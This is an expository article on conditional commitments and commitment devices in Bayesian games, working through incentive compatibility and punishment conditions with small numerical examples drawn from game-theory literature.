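# Conditional Commitments Between Players with Private Information

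## Background on private information and conditional commitment

A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose content depends on what others have committed to do. Examples include a shop's promise to match any competitor's price and a house buyer's contract that takes effect only if the seller also signs it. Game theorists care about such commitments because they let self-interested players sustain outcomes they otherwise could not, by making each side's cooperation depend on the other's.

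If everyone knows what everyone else wants, players can use conditional commitments to sustain almost any reasonable outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved this for two players. But people usually hide something when they deal with each other. For example, a buyer hides the highest price it would pay, and a country on the edge of war hides its army's weak points. It is harder to determine which outcomes self-interested players can sustain by conditional commitment when each of them knows something that the others do not.

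*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies conditional commitment between players with private information, with computer agents in mind. Software could in principle let others inspect its inner workings and commit to complex conditions far more easily than a person can, so the paper treats perfect commitment as an upper bound on how well advanced agents could cooperate. It also distinguishes two reasons why rational players end up with bad outcomes: they may be unable to commit to a better one, and they may have an incentive to misrepresent what they know. Commitment devices directly address the first problem, but it is much less obvious how far they help with the second.

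### Games in which players hide something

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced the standard way to model private information. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Chance draws both firms' private characteristics, here their costs, from a probability distribution that both firms know. Each firm then learns its own costs and has to reason about the other's. Because both firms know the rules of this expanded game, ordinary game theory applies even though neither knows the other's costs.

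Harsanyi called a player's private information its type. The type of player i, written t_i, could be its costs, its valuation, or its military strength. A Bayesian game consists of a set of players, a set of possible types for each player, a set of actions for each player, a probability distribution q over the possible combinations of types (the prior), and a payoff u_i(t, a) for each player i, which may depend on everyone's types t and actions a. All of this is common knowledge. Chance draws the types according to q, and each player observes only its own.

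*Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, calls the shared prior a strong assumption because it implies that two players can disagree about the odds only if they have received different information. Anyone who applies the theory to a real negotiation has to supply a value for q, and a wrong value can make a lie look unprofitable when it isn't.

A Bayesian game has three stages, which differ in who knows what.

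| Stage | Does a player know its own type? | Does it know the others' types? | Payoff that matters to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | No | No | Average over all combinations of types |
| Interim | Yes | No | Average over the others' types, given its own |
| Ex post | Yes | Yes | The actual payoff |

A player's strategy specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for each type the player might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no type of any player can gain by switching. For every player i and every type t_i, the chosen action a_i(t_i) must maximise the expected value of u_i(t, a_i, a_−i(t_−i)) given t_i, where "−i" stands for everyone except i.

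Checking this condition ex ante or interim gives the same result. If some type that can occur could do better with another action, the player could change its plan for that type alone and raise its ex ante average payoff. A plan that is best on average is therefore also best for every type that can occur.

The terms a player will accept depend on whether it commits before or after learning its private information. A buyer who signs before learning its valuation will accept terms that are good on average, even if they are bad for one of its types. A buyer who already knows its valuation compares the terms with what it could get without them at that valuation. Kalai and colleagues raised the question of which timing to use but left it open. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends their result to hidden types and has the players commit at the interim stage,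 when each knows its own type. This stage is also natural for bargaining, since the parties usually know beforehand what a deal is worth to them.

### What players can do together, and to each other

Kalai and colleagues use a small game to show why coordination needs more than separate choices. Two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. Suppose the players want equal expected payoffs. If they randomise independently, the best they can do is to each fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an expected payoff of only 3.125 because they too often both fight or both relinquish. If they instead watch the same fair coin, with only player 1 fighting on heads and only player 2 on tails, each expects 5.

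The coin is an example of a correlated strategy, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. Every pair of independent lotteries is also a correlated strategy, but many correlated strategies, including the coin, do not come from independent lotteries. In a Bayesian game the desired behaviour can vary with the types, so a target policy, written μ, assigns a correlated strategy to each combination of types. It describes the outcome that somebody hopes to sustain.

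Threats need a definition as well. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can to their strategy. In the simple case where a player's payoff depends on its own type and not on the others', the minmax payoff of type t_i is

v_i(t_i) = min over τ of max over a_i of u_i(t_i, a_i, τ),

where τ runs over everything that the other players can jointly do, lotteries included. In the fighting game the minmax payoff is 2. The harshest thing an opponent can do is fight, and the best reply is to fight back.

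An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least its minmax payoff. No threat can keep a player in an agreement that gives it less, because the player can always leave and secure its minmax payoff on its own.

### Commitments that chase each other in a circle

Conditional commitments can contradict each other when each player ties their own action directly to the other's. For example, two shops might each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Shop 1's price p_1 must then equal p_2 − 50, while p_2 must equal p_1 − 50. Substituting one into the other gives p_1 = p_1 − 100, so no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

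Conditional commitments can fail to determine an outcome, either because several outcomes are consistent with them or because none is. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without commitments both defect and get 1. If both commit to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the commitments, and nothing determines which will happen. If one player commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome is consistent with their commitments.

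Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, raise the same objection to contracts that respond to other people's actions. When such contracts conflict, someone outside the game has to choose the outcome, and the contracts were meant to make that person unnecessary. Howard's theory of metagames (1971), an earlier attempt to solve this problem, arranged commitments in an infinite hierarchy. At the lowest level a player chooses an action, and at each higher level the player chooses a rule for responding to the opponent's choice one level down. The theory is logically sound but hard to use, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that it found few applications because of its complexity.

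Their solution is to let a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. Each shop's advertisement then consists of a posted price p_i and a rule h_i for responding to the competitor's posted price. The selling prices are h_1(p_2) and h_2(p_1), which can be computed without solving an equation. If each shop posts $500 and undercuts the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

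### Commitment devices

The general version of an advertisement is a commitment device, an object that a player submits and that fixes its action as a function of the device submitted by the other player. Each player i has a set D_i of available devices. A response function R_i(d_1, d_2) gives the action that player i ends up taking when the players submit d_1 and d_2. The model needs no other structure. Because R_i is a function, every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions, so contradictory or ambiguous commitments cannot arise. Picking a device is then a move in an ordinary one-shot game, the commitment game, and one can look for its Nash equilibria in the usual way. (The game whose actions the players finally take is the base game.)

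Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce settlement that has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, or cooperate or defect without one. Lawyers recognise one another. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, a spouse earns the following, depending on their own choice (rows) and the other spouse's (columns).

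| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperates | No lawyer, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No lawyer, defects | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No other row beats the top row in any column, so hiring a flexible lawyer is a best choice whatever the other spouse does. It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate. In repeated games, players can cooperate because they fear later retaliation, but this game is played only once and the retaliation is built into the commitment device.

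The two rows without a lawyer make the commitment scheme voluntary. Voluntary here means that a player who declines to commit takes its chosen action whatever device it faces, and that the other player's device cannot detect which action that is. A flexible lawyer therefore defects against every unrepresented spouse, including one who intended to cooperate. Without the option to decline, the model would describe players already forced into a commitment scheme, and getting them to cooperate would be less of an achievement.

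### The theorem for players with nothing to hide

The lawyers produce cooperation in one game, and Kalai and colleagues proved that the method works in general. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a single voluntary set of commitment devices that works for every correlated strategy giving each player at least its minmax payoff, in the sense that some Nash equilibrium of the commitment game yields exactly that strategy's payoffs. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar, older result about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. The set of attainable payoffs is the same in both cases, but commitment devices make those payoffs attainable in a single round.

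In the proof, each device consists of a proposed correlated strategy x, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action s. If the proposals are identical, the response function adds the two numbers, discards the whole part of the sum, and uses the remaining fraction to draw a pair of actions from x. If the proposals differ or either player leaves the proposal blank, both players take their fallback actions.

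To sustain a given target, each player proposes it, draws r uniformly at random, and draws its fallback action from the lottery that holds the other player to its minmax payoff. A player can deviate in two ways. First, it can choose r differently, but this doesn't change the distribution of the combined number, because adding a uniformly random number to any fixed number and discarding the whole part gives a uniformly random result. The construction therefore needs no trusted third party to generate that number. Second, a player can propose something else or refuse to commit, but then it faces the other's fallback lottery and gets at most its own minmax payoff, which is no more than the target gives it.

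In the fighting game, fighting is the better action whatever the opponent does. A shared coin flip can't achieve the target by itself, because the player assigned to relinquish would fight anyway. The only equilibrium without commitments gives each player a payoff of 2, but commitments let the players reach the target of 5 each in equilibrium.

The same technique extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate their punishment. Sustaining every possible target exactly requires infinitely many devices, except in very special games. A finite set is enough if probabilities are limited to multiples of 1/n for some fixed whole number n.

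The theorem lets us check whether an outcome is sustainable by computing each player's minmax payoff and seeing whether the outcome gives them at least that much. If it does, an equilibrium with that outcome exists, but the players may not reach it. The same argument shows that many other equilibria exist, some of them much worse for everybody. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office full of blank contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expect that some talk beforehand would usually solve this coordination problem.

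Other objections concern the devices themselves. Conditioning on a device requires seeing it, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on training agents to make commitments, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025)

 objects that agents may be unwilling or unable to reveal their commitment strategies in practice. There is also a worry about hand-picked devices. As Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, point out, both Kalai and colleagues and Forges avoid an infinite regress by restricting which contracts the players may write. Peters and Szentes think it unsatisfactory to choose the set of contracts with the desired outcome already in view, and they allow every contract that players can write in a fixed formal language. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a device which cooperates only with one exact counterpart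 will punish a differently written device that would have behaved identically, a weakness that they address by writing the devices as computer programs.

### When a device also carries a message

Kalai and colleagues included one example with private information. A treasure is buried in one of three places, each equally likely, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and Player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own place. Nobody lives at the third. The players cannot talk, and each makes a single move to one of the places.

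Without devices, both players reach the treasure at most two times in three. A player who finds nothing at home must guess between the other two places, so its own chance of reaching the treasure is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the chance that both players reach it cannot be higher.

Each player now has two devices, one stubborn and one flexible. The stubborn device always stays at home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. Each player submits the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible device otherwise. The players now meet at the treasure every time. Each player's choice of device reveals what that player knows to the other player's device, even though the players don't talk to each other.

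This works smoothly because the two players want the same thing, so neither could gain by submitting the stubborn device when its home is empty. A buyer and a seller have conflicting interests, so we cannot draw conclusions about them from the treasure game.

### A small game with conflicting interests

Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, discuss a game from Koren (1992) that is nearly as small, but in which the players can gain by lying. Two players each choose c or d. Each player is independently of type n with probability p and of type g otherwise.

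Player 1 prefers c. If it is of type n, it also needs to coordinate with player 2. It gets 3 if both play c, 1 if both play d, and 0 if they choose differently. If it is of type g, it gets 3 from playing c and 1 from playing d, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 prefers d. Its type n gets 3 if both play d, 1 if both play c, and 0 otherwise. Its type g gets 3 from d and 1 from c, whatever player 1 does.

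Without devices or communication, hidden types can prevent the players from coordinating in this game. Type g of player 1 always plays c, and type g of player 2 always plays d. Let x be the probability that player 2 plays c. For type n of player 1, playing c is worth 3x and playing d is worth 1 − x, so c is better only if x is above 1/4. Only type n of player 2 ever plays c, and that type occurs with probability p. If p is below 1/4, type n of player 1 must therefore play d. By the same reasoning, type n of player 2 must play c. This is the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and in it two players of type n always get nothing when they meet, because each chooses the action that matches a type g opponent.

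The target policy that Forges and Salomon examine does much better. If both players are of type n, they both play c or both play d, each with probability 1/2. If only one is of type n, both play the type-g player's favourite action. If both are of type g, each plays its own favourite action. The policy is ex post efficient, meaning that whatever the players' types, no other choice of actions would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

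If everybody could see the types, we could check the policy against the minmax payoffs. Player 2 can hurt type n of player 1 most by playing c with probability 1/4, which makes type n indifferent between its two actions. Both actions are then worth 3/4, so type n's minmax payoff is 3/4. Type g can get 3 by playing its favourite action, whatever its opponent does, so its minmax payoff is 3. The same figures hold for player 2. Minmax payoffs are in brackets.

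| Types of players 1 and 2 | Actions under the target policy | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, n | Fair coin between (c, c) and (d, d) | 2 (3/4) | 2 (3/4) |
| n, g | (d, d) | 1 (3/4) | 3 (3) |
| g, n | (c, c) | 3 (3) | 1 (3/4) |
| g, g | (c, d) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |

Type n gets strictly more than its minmax payoff in every row where it appears. Type g gets exactly its minmax payoff, but the theorem requires no more than that, so commitment devices can sustain the whole policy when types are known.

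In the devices for the top row, each player proposes the fair coin and adds a randomly chosen number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, both play c, and if they differ, both play d. If a player makes any other proposal, the other plays its punishing lottery, and the deviator's expected payoff is at most 3/4 instead of 2.

If the types were known, the players would hardly need conditional commitments to sustain the policy. In each of the lower three rows, the prescribed actions are already the only Nash equilibrium. In the top row, a public coin flip would be enough, since neither player wants to deviate alone from the outcome it selects. Any difficulty in sustaining the policy must therefore come from the hidden types.

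When types are private, the policy can respond only to what players report or reveal about themselves, so it must give no type a reason to imitate another. The punishment condition also changes. Players who do not know a deviator's type cannot tailor the punishment to it, so they need a single threat that deters every type the deviator might be.

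## Checking that no player gains by misreporting its type

In the treasure game, each player's choice of device revealed what that player knew. Every commitment that depends on a hidden type works this way. Suppose a target policy sets a higher price for buyers with high valuations than for buyers with low ones. A device cannot verify its owner's valuation, so the policy can work only if high-valuation buyers submit one device and low-valuation buyers submit another. But a high-valuation buyer can submit the low-valuation device, and the seller's device will respond as it would to a low-valuation buyer. Choosing a device therefore amounts to reporting a type, and the report can be false.

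DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this problem by letting players prove their types. When players can't, a policy is sustainable only if no player would rather submit another type's device.

### The condition, term by term

A policy that meets this requirement is incentive compatible (IC). For every player i and every pair of types t_i and s_i, it must satisfy

Σ q(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(t, μ(t_i, t_−i)) ≥ Σ q(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(t, μ(s_i, t_−i)),

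where both sums run over the other players' possible types t_−i, and t = (t_i, t_−i) is the true combination of types.

The left side is the payoff type t_i expects if everyone reports truthfully. The factor q(t_−i | t_i) is the probability type t_i assigns to the others having types t_−i. The policy μ(t_i, t_−i) gives the actions that follow from truthful reports, and u_i is player i's payoff from those actions. The right side is the payoff the same type expects if it reports s_i while the others report truthfully.

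The two sides differ only in the report. A player that lies keeps its own beliefs and tastes, so on the right t_i stays in q and u_i, and s_i appears only inside μ. It is easy to compare the honest payoffs of two different types by mistake, but that comparison does not determine whether either type would lie.

A player with m types can misreport in m(m − 1) ways, each with its own inequality. The two-type coordination game therefore has two inequalities per player and four in all. The inequalities are linear in the probabilities that μ assigns to actions, so a linear-programming solver can search for the best IC policy. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) traces this observation to a 1982 article by the economist Roger Myerson.

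Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a trustworthy mediator who collects confidential reports and then recommends an action to each person. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone both to report honestly and to obey the recommendation. Commitment devices ensure obedience because a submitted device fixes the action.

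Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives an example without private information in which one outcome pays each of two players 4, but one of them would gain by departing from it. A mediator whose recommendations they are free to ignore can get them at most 3.33 each. Each player's minmax payoff is 1, so commitment devices can sustain the payoff of 4. These devices remove the need to give players an incentive to obey, but when types are hidden, players still need an incentive to report them honestly.

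### Why more elaborate devices do not escape the condition

The revelation principle implies that no arrangement, even one with several rounds of messages or devices that anticipate lies, can sustain a policy that fails the IC test. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian games.

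Myerson illustrates the principle with a sale. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $20 or $100 to a buyer. The values are independent, and each player's two are equally likely. A mediator proposes that they trade at the midpoint of their reported values if the buyer's is higher. A seller with value $0 expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly but $45 from claiming $80, so the plan is not incentive compatible.

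The plan still has equilibria, but they involve lying. In one of them, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest, so they trade at $90 if the buyer's value is $100 and don't trade otherwise. A simpler plan can build in the seller's lie by treating every seller report as $80 and proposing $90 only if the buyer reports $100. This plan produces the same outcomes, and nobody has a reason to lie under it.

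The same step works for any equilibrium of any arrangement. The mediator asks each player for its true type, works out what each type would have done in the original equilibrium, and carries out the result. If a player could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original arrangement by acting as another type would, so the original would not have been an equilibrium.

In any equilibrium of a commitment game, whatever the set of devices, each type submits a device, possibly chosen at random. Let μ(t) be the resulting distribution of actions when the true types are t. If type t_i instead chose its device as type s_i does, the actions would follow μ(s_i, t_−i), because the other devices respond only to the device they face. In equilibrium this switch cannot raise t_i's expected payoff, so μ satisfies the IC inequality. Forges proved that a policy satisfying IC can also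 be achieved in an equilibrium if it is interim individually rational (INTIR), meaning that suitable punishments exist.

The argument assumes that every type can submit every device and that a player knows only its own type when it submits one. Forges and colleagues note that the revelation principle fails when several principals compete for the same agents by offering them mechanisms. They avoid this problem by letting each agent see only its own principal's offer, so that an agent knows only its type when it reports. Having players submit their devices simultaneously has the same effect.

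### A threshold in the two-type coordination game

Under the target policy, two players of type n toss a fair coin to choose between (c, c) and (d, d). When type n meets type g, type n plays type g's favourite action. Type g can't gain by misreporting its type, because reporting truthfully already gives it 3, the highest payoff in the game.

If player 1 is of type n and reports this honestly, it gets 2 on average against another type n, which it meets with probability p, and 1 against type g. Its expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If it poses as type g, a type-n partner yields and both play c, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. But against a real type g, each device plays the action its owner supposedly prefers, the actions clash, and player 1 gets 0. Its expected payoff from posing is therefore 3p.

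Honesty is at least as good as misreporting if 1 + p ≥ 3p, that is, if p is at most 1/2. Forges and Salomon give this threshold for both players.

| Probability p of type n | Type n's payoff from honesty | Type n's payoff from posing as g | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Just |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | No |

The policy fails when flexible players are common, even though one might expect cooperation to be easiest then. A player that pretends to be stubborn gains if its partner gives way and loses if its partner is stubborn too, so its expected gain from pretending rises as flexible partners become more common.

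### Why harsher punishment does not help

Harsher punishments do not deter a player from misreporting its type. Punishments in a commitment game are triggered by an unexpected device, and a player that misreports its type submits an expected one. When player 1 of type n poses as type g, it submits the same device as an honest type g, so player 2's device responds identically to both. Lowering the minmax payoff from 3/4 to minus a million would therefore leave both columns of payoffs in the table unchanged.

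One could attach a penalty to the type-g device itself, but the penalty would also apply to honest players of type g. In this game they would refuse, because the policy gives type g exactly its minmax payoff of 3, and any penalty would reduce the payoff below that.

### Giving up some efficiency to make lying unattractive

Changing what the policy prescribes can still fix the failing case. The calculation below is not in Forges and Salomon, but it uses only their payoffs.

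Type g must expect at least 3, and no outcome gives it more, so it must get 3 every time. It can do this only by always playing its favourite action. The coin toss between two players of type n can stay as it is, since it gives honest players as much as they can jointly get. That leaves the meeting between type n and type g to adjust. Suppose the type-n player now yields only with probability x and otherwise plays its own favourite action, so that the two miscoordinate.

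An honest type n gets 2 against another type n and x on average against type g, so it expects 2p + (1 − p)x. If it poses as type g, its type-n partner yields with probability x, and its expected payoff is 3px. Honesty is at least as good when

2p + (1 − p)x ≥ 3px, or equivalently x(4p − 1) ≤ 2p.

For p above 1/2, x can therefore be at most 2p/(4p − 1). At p = 0.7 the limit is 1.4/1.8 = 7/9. Honesty is then worth 1.4 + 0.3 × 7/9, or about 1.63, and posing is worth the same amount, 2.1 × 7/9. At the threshold p = 1/2, the formula gives x = 1, which is the original policy.

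Treating the two players differently would not raise the average. Let x_1 and x_2 be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 yield when they are of type n and their partner is of type g. Two players of type n can get at most 4 between them, so adding their two IC conditions gives

4p + (1 − p)(x_1 + x_2) ≥ 3p(x_1 + x_2).

The average of x_1 and x_2 is therefore again at most 2p/(4p − 1), so one player can yield less often only if the other yields more often.

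The repair works because miscoordination hurts a type n that poses as type g, but not a real type g. If its partner refuses to yield, a real type g still gets 3 from its favourite action, while the impostor gets 0. The repair leaves honest players of type n worse off. They now miscoordinate and get nothing in 2/9 of mixed pairs, which lowers their expected payoff from 1.7 to about 1.63. At p = 0.7, 42% of all pairs are mixed, so about 9% of all pairs miscoordinate when they could have avoided it if types were visible.

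These losses are small, but so is the gain from having devices here. At p = 0.7, players without devices could toss a public coin to decide whether all players of type n play c or all play d, while type g plays its favourite action as always. No player gains by deviating alone. Type n gets 2.1 when the coin favours its side and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 1.55. Devices raise that average to 1.63, but not to the 1.7 that would be possible if types were visible.

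The value x = 7/9 depends on knowing p exactly. If the designer believes that p is 0.7 but it is really 0.8, the limit on x is 1.6/2.2, or about 0.73, and type n will lie. Setting x = 2/3 avoids this. Posing as type g then gives type n an average of 2 against a type-n partner, the same as honesty, and 0 instead of 2/3 against type g. Lying therefore never helps, whatever p is, and at p = 0.7 type n's expected payoff is only about 0.03 lower than with x = 7/9.

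The lower value also protects against a leak. Myerson warns that the temptation to lie can grow if one party learns the other's report before making its own. With x = 7/9, a type n that learned its partner was also of type n would expect 2 from honesty and 3 × 7/9, or about 2.33, from posing as g. With x = 2/3 it would gain nothing by posing. (It might still prefer to refuse the deal after learning that its partner was of type g, but that is a different deviation.)

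So the players can achieve an efficient outcome despite hidden types if no type gains by imitating another. If some type would gain, the players have to make the outcome less efficient until it no longer does. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives a market example. A seller knows whether its goods are good or bad, but the buyer does not. In one plan, the seller of bad goods sells everything for $30, while the seller of good goods sells only a third of its supply, at $50 per unit. The seller of bad goods makes a profit of $10 whether it tells the truth or pretends that its goods are good. If the seller of good goods could sell more at that price, the seller of bad goods would gain by imitating it, so two thirds of the good supply goes unsold.

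Myerson compares plans with other incentive-compatible plans, and calls a plan incentive efficient if none of the others would be better for everyone. The original target policy is the wrong standard at p = 0.7, because no commitment device can achieve it.

### When correlated types relax the constraint

So far, the players' types have been independent. If types are correlated, the probabilities in the IC condition change. In the coordination game, the condition uses r, the probability a type-n player assigns to its partner also being type n, instead of p. The original policy satisfies the condition if r is at most 1/2. Posing as type g becomes more attractive if similar players tend to meet, because r is then higher than the overall share of type n, and less attractive if dissimilar players tend to meet.

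Correlation becomes far more useful if the players can also exchange money. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, characterise the auctions in which bidders' information about each other lets a seller earn as much as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, explain that the designer does this by attaching to each report a lottery whose expected value is zero for an honest player and negative for a liar.

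For example, suppose that type n meets another type n with probability 0.8, while type g meets type n with probability 0.4. Type n then expects 1.8 from honesty and 2.4 from posing as g, so the original policy fails the check. Now let anyone who reports type g pay 0.9 if the partner reports n and receive 0.6 if the partner reports g. For a real type g, this bet is worth −0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0. For a type n posing as g, it is worth −0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.6, which cancels the whole gain from lying, so the efficient policy now passes the check.

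The bet works as a penalty because the expected loss from it depends on the player's true type. If types were independent, both types of player would assign the same probabilities to the partner's report, so every bet would be worth the same to a player that misreports its type as to one that reports the same type truthfully.

When two players of type g meet, each is owed 0.6 from these bets and neither owes anything, so the money must come from outside. Kosenok and Severinov show that financing the bets without an outsider requires a further condition. Roughly, whenever the pattern of reports differs from what honesty would produce, it must be possible to rule out some player and report as the source of the difference. Otherwise one player could profit by making another appear to have lied. The condition holds for almost all distributions of types when there are at least three players and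 none has more types than the others have combinations of types, but it may not hold when there are only two players.

The bets can also become very large. Suppose type n meets type n with probability 0.71 and type g meets type n with probability 0.69, so that types are barely correlated. For a bet to be fair to type g and deter type n, the player taking it must lose about 6.5 on meeting type n and win about 14.5 on meeting type g, in a game where nobody can earn more than 3. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are risk averse or have limited liability, which caps what they can lose.

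Repeated play can sometimes replace monetary payments as an incentive to report truthfully. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2013), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, study players whose types change over time and who reward or penalise reports through later play. If types are correlated in a sufficiently informative way, very patient players can reach all feasible and individually rational payoffs. This method doesn't work in a commitment game that the players enter only once, because there is no later play in which to reward or penalise reports.

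Researchers also disagree about how often the necessary correlation exists. Among priors on a type space of fixed finite size, almost all satisfy Cremer and McLean's condition, so full extraction looks like the normal case. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this depends on considering a restrictive set of priors. Full extraction is generically impossible in a convex family of priors, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, if at least one prior in the family lets players with the same beliefs have different preferences. No bet on the other player's report can separate two types with the same beliefs about that report.

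Kosenok and Severinov assume a one-to-one link between a player's preferences and its beliefs. They defend it with the example of firms competing for mineral rights, where a firm's survey of the ground determines both its expected profit and its estimate of what its rivals have found. The assumption is much less plausible for a buyer whose valuation reflects its own needs, since the buyer may learn nothing about the seller's costs from those needs. The IC condition applies in full to such a buyer.

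## Checking how hard a deviating player can be punished

The IC condition covers a player that submits the device meant for another of its types. A player can also submit a device that nobody expects, or decline to commit. The other players' devices then switch to a punishment, so the player will stay in the agreement only if the punishment would leave it no better off. We can no longer check this by comparing each player's payoff under the target policy with its minmax payoff, because the punishers don't know which type they face.

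### One punishment for every type

A target policy μ is interim individually rational (INTIR) if, for each player i, the other players have a single punishment policy τ such that every type t_i satisfies

Σ q(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(t, μ(t)) ≥ max over a_i of Σ q(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(t, a_i, τ(t_−i)).

The left side is the same as in the IC condition. The right side is the payoff type t_i expects if it deviates and chooses its best action against the punishment. The condition holds when the others can settle in advance on one punishment that no type of player i prefers to keeping the agreement.

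The punishment τ may depend on the punishers' own types but not on t_i. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that several punishers can use such a policy only if they tell each other their types, and that in general it works only if they hide those types from the deviator. The maximum is outside the sum because the deviator has to choose one action without knowing the punishers' types.

Forges and Salomon call the minmax payoff v_i(t_i) the ex post level and call a payoff ex post individually rational if every type expects at least v_i(t_i). "Ex post" refers here to the punishers, who are assumed to know the deviator's type. The payoff compared with v_i(t_i) is still what each type expects at the interim stage.

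INTIR becomes simpler under independent private values, which means that types are independent and each player's payoff depends on its own type but not on the others'. A deviator then cares only about how likely each punishing action is, and not about which type of punisher takes it. We can therefore average τ over the punishers' types and treat it as a single lottery over their actions. If x_i(t_i) is the payoff that type t_i expects under the target, INTIR requires one lottery τ with

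x_i(t_i) ≥ max over a_i of u_i(t_i, a_i, τ) for every t_i.

### A punisher that cannot deter both types

Suppose a deviator is of type A or type B and can play a or b, while the punisher can play l or r. Type A gets 2 if it plays a against r. Type B gets 2 if it plays b against l. Every other combination gives the deviator 0. If each type plays its best action, type A gets 0 against l and 2 against r, while type B gets 2 against l and 0 against r.

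| Punishment | Type A gets | Type B gets |
|---|---|---|
| l | 0 | 2 |
| r | 2 | 0 |
| l with probability λ, otherwise r | 2(1 − λ) | 2λ |

A punisher that knows the deviating player's type can hold either type to 0, so both ex post levels are 0. A punisher that doesn't know the type can't hold both to 0, because the two payoffs in each row add up to 2.

A target that gives each type 1 passes INTIR because the punisher can hold both types to exactly 1 by flipping a fair coin between l and r. A target that gives each type 0.5 fails because, to hold type A to 0.5, the punisher must play l with probability at least 3/4, and type B then gets at least 1.5. An ex post check would have approved both targets because both are well above the ex post levels.

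The example also shows why INTIR doesn't give each type its own cut-off. If we write a target as (x_A, x_B), then (0, 2) passes because the punisher can play l, and (2, 0) passes because the punisher can play r. To admit both targets, each type's cut-off would have to be 0 or lower. The cut-offs would then admit (0, 0) as well, but no punishment holds both types to 0. In Forges and Salomon's terms, the INTIR payoffs do not form a "corner set". In this game a target passes if x_A + x_B is at least 2 and neither payoff is negative, so the boundary runs diagonally.

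A designer can therefore sometimes repair a target that gives type B too little by giving type A more. For example, the target (1.5, 0.5) passes. Type A now has more to lose by deviating, so the punisher can play r with probability 3/4 and concentrate on deterring type B.

In larger games, a linear-programming solver can check INTIR, as it can IC. For a given target, the inequalities are linear in the probabilities that make up τ, and there is one for each combination of the deviator's type and action. The solver either finds a punishment that satisfies them all or shows that none exists. Under independent private values, any failure also has a short proof, which is a weighting of the types under which every punishment leaves the deviator a higher weighted average payoff than the target does. In the example, equal weights prove that (0.5, 0.5) fails, because every punishment leaves the two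 types an average of at least 1. The weights need not match the prior probabilities of the types, because INTIR requires the punishment to deter a rare type as well as a common one.

Forges and Salomon analyse this game with payoffs half as large, and show that punishers can do better if the same players play it indefinitely and care only about their long-run average payoff. In the units used here, the punisher can then hold both types to 0.5. A deviator that keeps playing a reveals that it is type A, and the punisher can respond with l. To avoid this, the deviator would have to mix a and b in the same way whatever its type, so it would often play the action that is useless to it. If the punisher assigns probability p to type A, a deviator that hides its type can secure an average of only 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. A one-shot game has no earlier rounds to reveal the deviator's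 type, so a commitment device cannot achieve the target (0.5, 0.5).

### When one punishment is the harshest for every type

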